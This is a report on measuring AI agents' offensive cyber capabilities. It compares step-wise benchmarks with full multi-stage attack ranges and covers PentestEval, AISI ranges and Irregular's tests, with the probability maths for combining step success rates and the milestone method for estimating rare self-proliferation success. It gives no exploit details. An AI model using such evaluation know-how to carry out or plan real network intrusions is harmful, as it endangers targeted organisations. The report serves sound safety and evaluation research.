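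Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PentestEval*, test the stages of an attack separately on the same 12 scenarios that they use for whole attacks. At each stage, they give the model the experts' answer to the previous stage, so an early mistake can't spoil later scores. The averages for nine models look poor, but they measure different things:

| Stage | What the score measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
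| Gathering possible weaknesses | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 |
| Filtering out those that don't apply | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.55 |
| Choosing what to attack next | Agreement with the experts' priorities | 0.25 |
| Writing the attack | Share of attacks that work | 0.26 |
| Repairing an attack that won't run | Share that run after repair | 0.60 |

Only the last two scores are success rates. An overlap of 0.29 means that 29% of the entries across the model's and the experts' lists appear in both. An attack may still succeed with an overlap this low, because the attacker may need only one entry, provided it is the right one. When Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4o through the stages in order, it completed 31% of whole attacks. Multiplying its five stage scores would have predicted about 1%.

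They then replaced GPT-4o's work with the experts' answers, one stage after another. Each version of the test had 36 runs, three for each scenario. Using the experts' answers for gathering raised success from 31% to 50%. Adding their filtering raised it to 53%, a difference of one run that could easily be chance. Adding their choice of what to attack next raised it to 67%. The remaining failures must have come from writing and repairing the attacks.

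Yang and colleagues single out the choice of the next attack as a major bottleneck, though improving it added five successes while better gathering added seven. The order of replacement may also matter, since choosing well is probably worth less when the right weakness isn't on the list. Still, the experiment gives an estimate of how much better the whole attack would go if one part of it improved, which neither a separate step score nor a plain completion rate can provide.

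### When the same models took both kinds of test

In September 2026, Irregular compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests. The Atomic Challenges are 22 separate tasks in three groups. CyScenarioBench has ten multi-stage scenarios in which the agent must plan and carry out a full attack and recover from its own failures. In FrontierCyber, the agent must break into real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses.

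| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 15% (34 of 226) | 38% (86 of 226) |

GPT-6 Astra did only modestly better than its predecessor on the Atomic tests, but it more than doubled its predecessor's success rate on the multi-stage scenarios. It finished nine of those ten scenarios at least once.

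Irregular worked on the evaluation with OpenAI, which made both models, so the comparison isn't fully independent. It also covers only ten scenarios, and Irregular doesn't say how many attempts each model made, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals for the 27% and 59% figures.

The two kinds of test agree more closely in AISI's results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were about level on both. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives average scores on expert-level CTFs of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. An earlier report by The Decoder put Mythos Preview at 73%, so its score varied between reports by more than the gap between the two models. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview finished three runs in ten. GPT-5.5 finished two in ten according to The Decoder's GPT-5.5 article and three in ten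 according to AISI's later account.

The next models on the CTF list, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 52.4% and 48.6%. Only the two leaders had finished the range, so in this case the models with the highest single-step scores were also the ones that could complete a whole attack.

Single-step scores were a poor guide to how often those models would complete whole attacks. AISI reported in May that Mythos Preview had a perfect record on the six longest narrow tasks, but its newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The step scores also made the model's advance over earlier ones look smaller. In its first tests of Mythos Preview in April, AISI described "continued improvement" on CTFs and "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks.

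The longest tasks are not always the hardest for a model. GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-level CTFs but solved five of the six longest narrow tasks on every attempt. So a test suite can run out of long enough tasks while it still has hard ones.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026 AISI estimated how far two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by finding the closed model that each most resembled. Both trailed by more on the ranges than on the narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on the narrow suite, but got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, on the ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it, on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, it fell below Claude Sonnet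 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyber security.

Both models therefore look further behind on whole attacks than on separate tasks. The lag is a rough estimate of how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with today's best attack capabilities and use it without the developer's safeguards. Defenders who relied on the narrow suite alone would expect to have less time.

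The low token limit on narrow tasks doesn't seem to explain the difference. AISI repeated the comparison on all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. But a lag measured in months is coarse, because it depends on when companies released their models. For GLM-5.2, the difference between a lag of four months and one of almost seven is a single version of Claude Opus. AISI also treats the range comparison as the weaker evidence, since it has few ranges. The figures also date quickly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, has since overtaken GLM-5.2 but remains well behind the leading American models.

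### The Hack The Box contest

In March 2025 the security training company Hack The Box and the research group Palisade Research ran a 48-hour contest between AI agents and people. Its 20 puzzles covered cryptography and reverse engineering. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of the puzzles, and the best AI team placed 20th out of 403 teams.

*HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents*, a Help Net Security article about a later product launch by the company, describes the 19 solved puzzles from the contest as simple, one-step problems. But it says people far outperformed the AI teams on "the final multi-step challenges".

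That contrast fits badly with the original report. The five leading AI teams each left only one puzzle unsolved, so they can't have struggled with several multi-step challenges. Hack The Box wrote at the time that the reason was "still uncertain", and guessed that the puzzle might have required inspecting a program while it ran, or that the program's code was heavily disguised. Neither guess has much to do with linking one step to the next. Most human teams also left puzzles unsolved, and only 19 of about 150 active teams completed all 20. The contest is good evidence that AI agents could solve many separate puzzles in 2025, but it provides almost none about whole attacks.

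### Ceilings, chain skills and difficulty

Irregular's separate tasks may have moved less than its multi-stage scenarios simply because they were close to their ceiling. A score of 94% can rise by only six points, however much the model improves. One way to allow for this is to compare the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On the multi-stage scenarios, the odds rose by a factor of 3.9:

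0.27 / 0.73 ≈ 0.37, and 0.59 / 0.41 ≈ 1.44

If the odds of success had risen by the same factor on the separate tasks, network attack simulation would have gone from 94% to 98%, vulnerability research and exploitation from 85% to 96%, and evasion from 51% to 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, 100% and 52%. The first two groups improved at least as much as this calculation predicts, so the 100% ceiling is enough to explain why their gains look small. The ceiling can't explain why evasion rose by only one point, and evasion may be a bottleneck for whole attacks.

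The evasion average may hide improvement on some tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 separate tasks at least once and scored 100% in the other two groups, so the two it never solved must be evasion tasks. Two complete failures in a small group would hold the average down even if the model had become more reliable on some of the other evasion tasks.

FrontierCyber also supports the ceiling explanation. The odds of success rose by a factor of about 3.5, nearly as much as on the multi-stage scenarios, although Irregular doesn't describe FrontierCyber's challenges as multi-stage. GPT-5.6 Sol started low on both tests. The comparison is imperfect, though, because finding an unknown flaw and building a working attack on it may take a lot of planning.

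A second possibility is that whole attacks require skills that step tests don't measure, such as planning, keeping track of what the agent has found and recovering from mistakes. There is direct evidence of this for planning. Yang and colleagues found that models choosing their next attack judged each weakness in isolation and overlooked which one had to come first. Telling the models the correct aim of each step raised their average agreement with the experts from 0.25 to 0.50. A normal step test gives the agent that aim at the start, so it can't reveal this kind of failure.

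Evidence about how well agents keep track of information is harder to interpret. In one test from *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to find a randomly generated value, carry out a series of other actions and then use the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed, and checkpoints showed that in many failed runs it had never found the value. Without the checkpoints, these failures would have looked like a problem with remembering or reusing the value. When the agent did find it, it usually finished the task.

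To test this diagnosis, Shao and colleagues sent some agents a short message that helped them tell the services on the network apart, and sent others a message of the same length with no useful content. Agents found the value in 95.4% of runs with the helpful message and 65.5% of runs with the empty one, so the apparent memory problem was largely a problem with an earlier step. But such an explanation may not carry over to a model's successor. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the helpful message made the agent less likely to find the value, and finding it no longer reliably led to success.

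The multi-stage scenarios may also contain harder steps. Differences in difficulty can produce large gaps even between tests that involve no long attack. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in the Hack The Box contest, where it solved 19 of 20 puzzles. A few weeks later, Anthropic reports, Claude solved none of the challenges in the DEF CON qualifier, one of the hardest CTFs. Both contests consisted of separate challenges.

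Evaluators could try to rule out this explanation by comparing separate tasks and multi-stage scenarios of equal difficulty, but they cannot always predict difficulty reliably. Irregular grouped its FrontierCyber challenges by how hard it expected them to be. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Human solving times predicted difficulty better in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Unguided models solved many of the puzzles that had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes or less, and none that had taken longer.

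Irregular's data therefore show that the ceiling explains much of the contrast but not the flat evasion score. They can't separate the effect of missing chain skills from that of harder steps, because the scenarios differ from the separate tasks in both respects. Success rates also multiply along a chain, so modest gains on each step can produce a large gain on the whole chain even if the agent hasn't become better at planning.

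The open-weight results come closer to isolating chain skills. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels of the narrow suite and kept up with it through step 11 of The Last Ones, then stalled. If Opus 4.6 were better at hard tasks in general, the difference should have appeared in the narrow suite too, although a suite with only eight expert tasks could have missed it. The next part of the range might also require a specific skill that the suite doesn't cover. AISI says it can't tell from the record of progress whether GLM-5.2 lacked the security skill for the step where it stalled or the ability to sustain a long plan.

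A better test would give the agent each step of one range separately, on the same machines and with the same weaknesses, then compare the results with unbroken runs. If the agent passed nearly every step from a starting point the tester had prepared but still failed most full runs, the difficulty of the steps could not explain the failures.

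## Combining step success rates into a pathway success rate

To compare separate steps with unbroken runs, an evaluator has to predict from an agent's success rate on each step how often it should complete all of them. Multiplying GPT-4o's stage scores from Yang and colleagues' tests gave far too low a figure, partly because several of the scores weren't success rates. Multiplying success rates can also give a wrong figure, because the rates an evaluator can measure are usually not the ones that should be multiplied.

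### The chain rule

Suppose an agent attempts the five-step data theft 1,000 times, and each attempt is a single pass, so the first failed step ends it. Say 900 attempts pass step 1, and 810 of those pass step 2. Then 729 pass step 3, 656 pass step 4 and 590 pass step 5. The share that completes the theft is:

900/1000 × 810/900 × 729/810 × 656/729 × 590/656 = 590/1000

Every count between the first and the last cancels, so the equation would hold for any other counts. In the usual notation, where the bar means "given":

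P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

This is the chain rule of probability. Each factor is a *conditional success rate*, the chance of passing a step given that the agent passed the earlier ones and left the system in a particular state. In the example, every factor is about 90%, and the product is 59%. Either 3a or 3b counts as passing step 3.

The chain rule is exact and doesn't assume that the steps are independent. An evaluator introduces that assumption by replacing a conditional rate with a rate from a separate test. A separate test of step 4, for example, starts from a state the tester prepared rather than the state the agent's earlier steps produced. In the full chain, step 4 can be harder than in the test if the agent has already set off alarms, or easier if it has learned something about the network that the tester didn't supply.

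In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) call one version of this substitution the "transport assumption". It holds that an agent in real use is never more likely to succeed at a step than it was from the prepared state. Their guarantees about real use depend on this assumption, and they note that the step tests don't check it.

A second problem would remain even with perfectly prepared states, because the runs that reach step 4 are not a fair sample of all runs. They tend to be runs on weaker networks or runs in which the agent happened to start well, so they are likely to do better than average on step 4 too.

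### What an evaluator can conclude from 90% a step

Suppose separate tests show that an agent passes each of the five steps on 90% of targets, and nobody has recorded which targets it failed on. If a different 10% of targets defeats it at each step, half of all targets defeat it somewhere, and the pathway success rate is 50%. If the same 10% defeats it at every step, the rate is 90%. The truth can lie anywhere between. In general, for step rates p₁ to pₙ:

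1 − (sum of the failure rates) ≤ P(all steps) ≤ lowest step rate

The lower limit is zero if the steps' failure rates add up to more than 100%. For 32 steps with a 90% success rate each, the failure rates add up to 320%, so the pathway success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

If the five steps are independent, the pathway success rate is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which is below the midpoint of the 50% to 90% range. This figure is right only if the chance of failing one step doesn't depend on whether another step fails, which seems unlikely for networks. A company that updates its software late probably also manages its passwords badly.

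For example, suppose half the targets are easy and the agent passes every step on them. The other half are hard, and it passes each step 80% of the time. Each step still averages 90%, but the pathway success rate is:

½ × 1⁵ + ½ × 0.8⁵ ≈ 66%

The conditional rates also rise from 90% at step 1 to 94% at step 5, although the agent gets no better on any target. Runs on hard targets are more likely to fail early, so the remaining runs are increasingly on easy ones.

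A shared cause matters far more when success is rare. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which one hidden factor determines the outcome of every attempt in a campaign. If that factor is favourable 10% of the time, each step has a 10% success rate when tested on fresh campaigns. Multiplying five of these rates gives one chance in 100,000, but the true chance of completing all five steps is one in ten. An evaluator who uses low step rates to argue that a pathway is practically impossible relies heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent.

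Dependence between steps can also make the pathway success rate lower than an estimate that assumes independence. An agent that gets through the early steps quickly but conspicuously may alert defenders, making the later steps harder. Evaluators can narrow the range of plausible pathway rates by running all the step tests on the same set of targets and recording which failures coincide. This still doesn't capture how the agent's earlier actions affect later steps.

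### How length magnifies small differences

If every conditional rate is the same, the pathway success rate is that rate raised to the power of the number of steps. It falls quickly as the chain gets longer:

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 72% |

An agent that seems close to perfect on single steps can therefore fail most long attacks, and a small improvement per step can change that. Over 32 steps, the length of The Last Ones, a success rate of 96.3% per step gives a completion rate of 30%, and 98.4% per step gives 60%. The completion rate doubles because the failure rate per step falls by more than half, from 3.7% to 1.6%, though the two agents would look nearly the same on a chart of step scores.

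Step tests of ordinary size can't reliably distinguish these two agents. In ten attempts at a step, the weaker agent would succeed every time with 69% probability and the stronger one with 85% probability. In the 350 attempts that AISI's narrow suite allows, the weaker agent would fail about 13 times and the stronger one about five or six times, a gap that chance could produce. An evaluator would need around 900 independent attempts by each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. About 40 runs by each agent on the full range would give the same chance, because their success rates there, 30% and 60%, are much further apart than their step success rates.

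A perfect score also leaves the pathway success rate uncertain. An agent that passes 100 out of 100 attempts could still have a true success rate as low as 96.4%, the lower end of the exact 95% interval. Over 32 equal and independent steps, the completion rate could then be anywhere from 31% to 100%. This problem is separate from tasks being too easy. It would remain even if the tasks were exactly as hard as the steps of the real attack, because the score would still lie in the narrow band near 100% where small differences in the step success rate change the completion rate most.

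### The constant-failure-rate model

Most pathways don't come with a natural count of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the problem by measuring length in the time a person would need. He proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time, however far it has got. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope:

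P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the agent's half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a day's work 50% of the time completes two days' work 25% of the time. The model follows from the chain rule if a task is a long sequence of equal subtasks, the agent must pass every one, and failures are independent. Dividing the task more finely doesn't change the result, because a 60-minute job has the same chance of success as six 10-minute jobs in a row.

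Under this model, an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 90% of the time on tasks about a seventh as long, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long.

Ord tested the idea on results that the research organisation METR had published for 170 tasks in software, security, reasoning and machine learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and 80% on 15-minute tasks. The ratio of the two times is 0.25, which he considered close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise. He judged by eye that the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's more complicated one, and he called for a proper statistical comparison.

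People fit the model less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord gives 6.25% as the model's prediction for 12 hours, but that figure halves the success rate each time the task length doubles. The model halves it every hour and a half, so after eight half-lives it predicts about 0.4%, and the gap is much larger than he reported. People may be better at correcting their mistakes. Ord also suggests a more mundane explanation, that the human results pool people of different ability.

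### Does failure become less likely as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter that lets the failure rate change during a task. A value of 1 means the rate is constant, and a lower value means it falls the longer the agent goes without failing. He found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people.

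This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all. The change matters most for long pathways. On a task four times as long as an agent's half-life, a constant rate predicts 6% success, while a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6 predicts 20%. On short tasks, the change lowers predicted success, from about 90% to about 81% for a task one-seventh as long as the half-life.

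Hamilton was more cautious about the Weibull curve. It fitted better than METR's own curve for seven models and worse for seven others, but the two differ greatly at the extremes. Ord notes that their estimates of the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

Ord had raised a more basic objection in a footnote to his first paper. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling failure rate even if the rate is constant within each task, just as mixing easy and hard targets raised the conditional rates in the earlier example. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against task length can't distinguish this effect from a failure rate that falls within tasks. When he simulated tasks of varied difficulty, each with a constant failure rate, the fitted Weibull value was 0.53, so Hamilton's values don't show that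 agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task.

Zhao avoids this problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. An agent with a constant failure rate is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as it is to complete a two-hour task once. If it completes both one-hour runs less often than the two-hour task, its failure rate falls during a task. If it completes both more often, the rate rises.

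Zhao found that this test didn't clearly show a falling rate for any model in METR's data. For the five leading models in METR's first data release, the evidence suggested a rising rate. The evidence from the second release was less clear, and the result disappeared for tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people. The test also relies on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, including that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length and that a long task is like a short task that goes on for longer. An apparent rise might only mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people.

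So an evaluator has no good reason to assume that an agent halfway through an attack will probably finish it, or that its failure rate is the same at every step. A constant rate is still a useful baseline, because departures from it can suggest where an agent has trouble.

AISI's ten April runs of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones allow a rough check of this kind. AISI did not publish the comparison, and it is only simple arithmetic on a small sample. Three finishes in ten over 32 steps imply a rate of 96.3% a step, if every step is equally hard. The expected number of steps completed is the sum of the chances of passing step 1, of getting as far as step 2, and so on:

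0.963 + 0.963² + … + 0.963³² ≈ 18

The observed average was 22 steps. All of the difference comes from the failed runs, which averaged about 18 steps, while the model predicts 12. Claude Opus 4.6's results differ from the model's predictions in the same direction. Under the model, its average of 16 steps implies a completion rate of about 22%, but it finished none of its ten runs. At that rate, all ten runs would fail about 9% of the time.

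Both agents seem to have failed later than a constant rate would predict. The harder steps may come late in the attack, or some runs may have used up their token budget, which is more likely to stop an agent late than early. But ten runs are too few to reject the constant-rate model. With a true completion rate of 46%, well inside the 7% to 65% interval for Mythos Preview, the same model would predict an average of 22 steps. The check also counts steps, whereas Ord counts the minutes a human would take, and the 32 steps surely don't take a person equally long.

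### Alternative routes

Multiplication applies to steps that are all necessary. For alternatives, the easier calculation is the chance that every one of them fails. If an attacker has three independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success, and can try them all, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

Suppose three attack routes each work on 20% of targets. An evaluator who tested only one route would report 20%. The share of targets on which at least one route works depends, as with steps, on whether failures coincide. If all three routes fail on the same targets, the share stays at 20%. If no two routes work on the same target, it rises to 60%.

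The attacker must also be able to try again after a failure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the research organisation SaferAI, uses "OR" when an attacker can attempt every alternative and "CHOICE" when it can attempt only one. A real network may fall between the two, because a failed attempt can alert defenders. If each failure halved the next route's chance of success, three routes that each started at 20% would give a 32% chance overall.

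Routes that share steps need more care. The data theft's two routes, through 3a and 3b, each have a 59% chance if every step independently has a rate of 90%. Treating them as two separate attacks would give 1 − 0.41², or 83%. But the routes differ only at step 3, and a failure at any other step ends both, so the correct calculation is:

0.9⁴ × (1 − 0.1²) ≈ 65%

The second option adds just six percentage points because step 3 was already likely to succeed. If 3a and 3b each had a 30% success rate, having both would raise the pathway's success rate from 20% to 33%.

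### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a way of making almost any event look improbable. Someone lists many stages that must all happen, gives each a moderately high probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. According to this objection, multiplying probabilities across many stages systematically understates risk.

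The objection has merit because people tend to judge each stage as though the earlier ones hadn't happened. If an attacker has passed four stages, probably either the attacker is skilled or the target is weak, and either should raise the estimate for the fifth. People are also reluctant to give probabilities like 99%, and often list the stages of one route but forget other routes.

An expert's reluctance to give high probabilities can by itself make the pathway estimate far too low. An expert who never goes above 90% for a stage can't give a five-stage attack more than 59%. If the same attack is divided into 14 stages, the highest possible estimate drops to 23%, and with 32 stages to 3%, even though the attack is no harder.

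The chain rule holds for any number of stages, so a wrong product must come from wrong probabilities or a wrong list of stages. Refusing to multiply fixes neither, because an expert who gives a single overall figure still has to weigh the same stages, but without showing how. It is better to ask for the probability of each stage on the explicit assumption that the attacker has completed all earlier ones, and to include alternative routes. Estimating the pathway twice, once in a few large stages and once in many small ones, is a useful check. A 90% stage split into two equally difficult halves should become two stages of about 95%. If the expert gives each half 90% instead, the final estimate depends on how the pathway was divided.

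Multiplying many step success rates can also overstate risk, either because the list of steps omits a necessary stage or because the rates come from tests in which the agent is told what to do next. Completion rates from whole runs, where they exist, are the best way to determine which error is larger in a given case.

### From benchmark scores to expected losses

Murray and colleagues apply this arithmetic to nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They estimate the yearly harm from each by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

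To estimate an attack's chance of success, they select the MITRE tactics it needs and multiply their probabilities. They ask experts to assume only that the previous tactic succeeded, not that all the earlier ones did. This shortcut is exact if an attacker can reach a tactic only by passing all the earlier ones, but experts have to keep that in mind. They considered building an attack tree for one typical network but decided against it, partly because a single network wouldn't represent the variety of real ones.

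Their worked example is ransomware against small companies by organised criminal groups, at first without meaningful help from AI. The estimates include 65% for lateral movement, 90% for collecting the data and 80% for the final damage. The steps together have a 6.4% chance of success, before the separate question of whether the victim pays. With ten groups making 200 attempts a year each, and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the expected harm is:

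10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

To add AI, Murray and colleagues use scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench is Zhang and colleagues' set of 40 puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from schemes that pay people for finding them. The experts see a benchmark task, assume that the attacker's AI can solve it and everything easier, and estimate how often the attacker would then pass a given step. The benchmark score therefore only describes the AI system, and an expert guesses the step probability from that description.

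Some of the pairings are weak. Murray and colleagues link lateral movement to Cybench, though they concede that neither of their two benchmarks suits it well. They also link Cybench to the ransom negotiation, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well the attacker could encrypt the victim's files. Neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people, which several of the nine attacks depend on.

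Nine of the 43 human experts the researchers approached made estimates for the small-company ransomware attack. Each had to provide about 50 estimates with ranges, discuss them with the others and then revise them. That was too much work to repeat, so for the other eight attacks the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers. On the ransomware attack, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

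The simulated experts' ranges for the same attack show how loosely the benchmarks constrain the steps. The table gives the most likely value for four of them, with the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile:

| Step | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 66% (18% to 93%) | 77% (25% to 92%) |
| Execution | 61% (10% to 92%) | 60% (23% to 90%) |
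| Privilege escalation | 76% (18% to 95%) | 82% (26% to 95%) |
| Lateral movement | 70% (45% to 86%) | 71% (46% to 89%) |

Multiplying the most likely values for all the steps gives about 11% with the AI of October 2025 and 14% with the stronger AI, compared with 6.4% without AI. These products are only a rough guide, because Murray and colleagues warn that combining most-likely values is statistically unsound. They instead draw random values from each expert's ranges many thousands of times, taking all the values in one draw from the same expert so that an optimistic expert's estimates stay together. This preserves the dependence that comes from the same person estimating every step. The method accounts for dependence between the steps themselves only through the benchmark score and the experts' assumption that the previous step succeeded.

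Estimated expected harm was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine attacks, and lower in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' predictions that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to those experts' ranges being narrower than the original estimates'. So at least some of the apparent benefit to defenders comes from the estimation method. The models also leave out any improvement in defences. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

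Expert judgement fills gaps in the data on attacks both with and without AI. Figures for attacks without AI are uncertain because criminals rarely publish their failures and victims can report only the attacks they notice. For attacks with AI, Murray and colleagues say that no objective data connect a benchmark score to an attacker's success at a step. They would prefer controlled studies that compare attackers with and without AI help, but these are expensive, and nobody could realistically run one on a state's best hackers attacking an espionage target.

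## Estimating rare success from prepared starting points

A risk model needs a success rate even for attacks that an agent almost never completes, and full runs are a poor way to estimate one. An agent that completes a task once in 1,000 runs will need 1,000 runs on average to produce its first success, and each run may last hours. Ten runs will almost certainly all fail, just as they would for an agent that could never succeed.

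*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) proposes a way to learn more from a small number of runs by testing the agent on one part of the task at a time and then combining the results.

### The milestone method

The *milestone method* has four steps:

1. The evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent has to pass in a fixed order.
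2. For each milestone, the evaluator sets up a *prepared state*, a starting point that looks as if the agent had already passed all the earlier ones. Phuong and colleagues did this by following a solution that a person had written.
3. The agent attempts each milestone several times from its prepared state.
4. The evaluator multiplies the success rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task.

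If the measured rates are the true conditional rates, the last step is to multiply them, following the chain rule of probability. This method spreads the evidence evenly across milestones. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent passes each one it reaches 20% of the time, so it completes the task 0.16% of the time. In 100 full runs, the agent attempts the second milestone about 20 times, the third about four times, and the fourth less than once on average. The evaluator learns a lot about the first milestone and almost nothing about the last. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the evaluator learns equally about all four.

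The gain in precision is large when success is rare. With N attempts at each milestone, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of the true rate, is roughly:

√[ (1/N) × sum of (1/pᵢ − 1) ]

Here pᵢ is the success rate at milestone i. For N full runs, the single term 1/p − 1 replaces the sum, where p is the success rate for the whole task. In the example, the sum is 16 and the single term is 624. So 100 attempts at each milestone give a standard error of about 40% of the true rate, while 100 full runs give about 250%. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues prove in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) that splitting a task this way never makes the estimate less precise for a given N.

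That comparison slightly favours milestones, because it uses 400 milestone attempts, while 100 full runs contain only about 125. But even 320 full runs, which contain about 400 milestone attempts, would leave a standard error of about 140%.

Phuong and colleagues used the method on tasks related to self-proliferation, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure or acquiring resources. One task, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Two models that are now long out of date, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, each attempted every milestone ten times without help and failed all forty attempts. For each milestone, Phuong and colleagues began by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updated on the ten failures. They combined the four results and estimated at least a 97.5% probability that the success rate for the whole task was below 1 in 2,700. Multiplying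 the four observed rates would have given zero, a much stronger conclusion than ten attempts per milestone can support.

By the same calculation, ten failed full runs would give a limit of about 28%. An evaluator would need around 10,000 failed full runs to lower the limit to 1 in 2,700.

Forty failures can support such a strong conclusion because an agent with even a modest chance of finishing must be fairly good at every milestone. If its success rate were the same at each milestone, an agent that completes the task 1% of the time would have to pass each one about 32% of the time. The chance that such an agent would fail all forty attempts is about 1 in 4 million. Unequal rates would make forty failures even less likely, because the agent would have to be even better at some milestones. The argument works only if the agent must pass all four milestones.

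### Multilevel splitting

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues trace the idea to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on how often particles pass through matter. That paper introduced a technique now known as *multilevel splitting*. The researcher sets several levels between the start of a simulation and the rare event, copies the simulations that reach the first level, and runs the copies until some reach the second. This repeats for each later level. Multiplying the shares that pass each level gives an estimate of how often the rare event occurs.

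*Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) explains that, for a fixed number of levels, the estimate is most precise when every level is equally hard to pass. The same is true of milestones. Three milestones with 90% success rates and one with 0.22% give the same overall rate as four at 20%, but 100 attempts at each would leave a standard error of about 210% of the true rate, hardly better than full runs. Evaluators can't always make milestones equally hard, because they have to be able to check each one.

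Multilevel splitting continues copies of a simulation from states that the simulation reached by itself, in the proportions in which it reached them. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) notes that the technique in principle requires sampling from these conditional distributions. A person, however, may prepare a state that the agent would seldom or never reach.

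*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a relative of the technique, called subset simulation, to language models. The method scores responses by severity and raises the threshold in stages. If a tenth of the responses pass each stage, three stages reach responses that occur once in 1,000. Researchers can divide a severity score into as many levels as they want, but a network attack has only the milestones that evaluators can identify.

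### Checking the method on ten tasks

To test whether milestone estimates are accurate, Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks, most of which agents completed often enough for 100 full runs to give a reasonable estimate of the true success rate. The tasks involved running code, using a command line, and solving logic and maths problems. Each had two to eight milestones, and each part depended on the result of the previous one. The agents used GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 and had to submit intermediate answers so that a program could check the milestones.

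Højmark and colleagues also made 100 attempts at each milestone. Each attempt at a later milestone continued from a randomly chosen successful attempt at the previous one, rather than from a human-written solution, which is closer to multilevel splitting. They graded the full runs in two ways. Under the strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order, while the other grading counted only the final answer.

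The table shows five of the tasks and the average for all ten. According to the milestone method, the true rate should fall below the upper limit with 97.5% probability.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Full runs, every milestone in order | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle hunt through folders | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% |
| Quantities of freon | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
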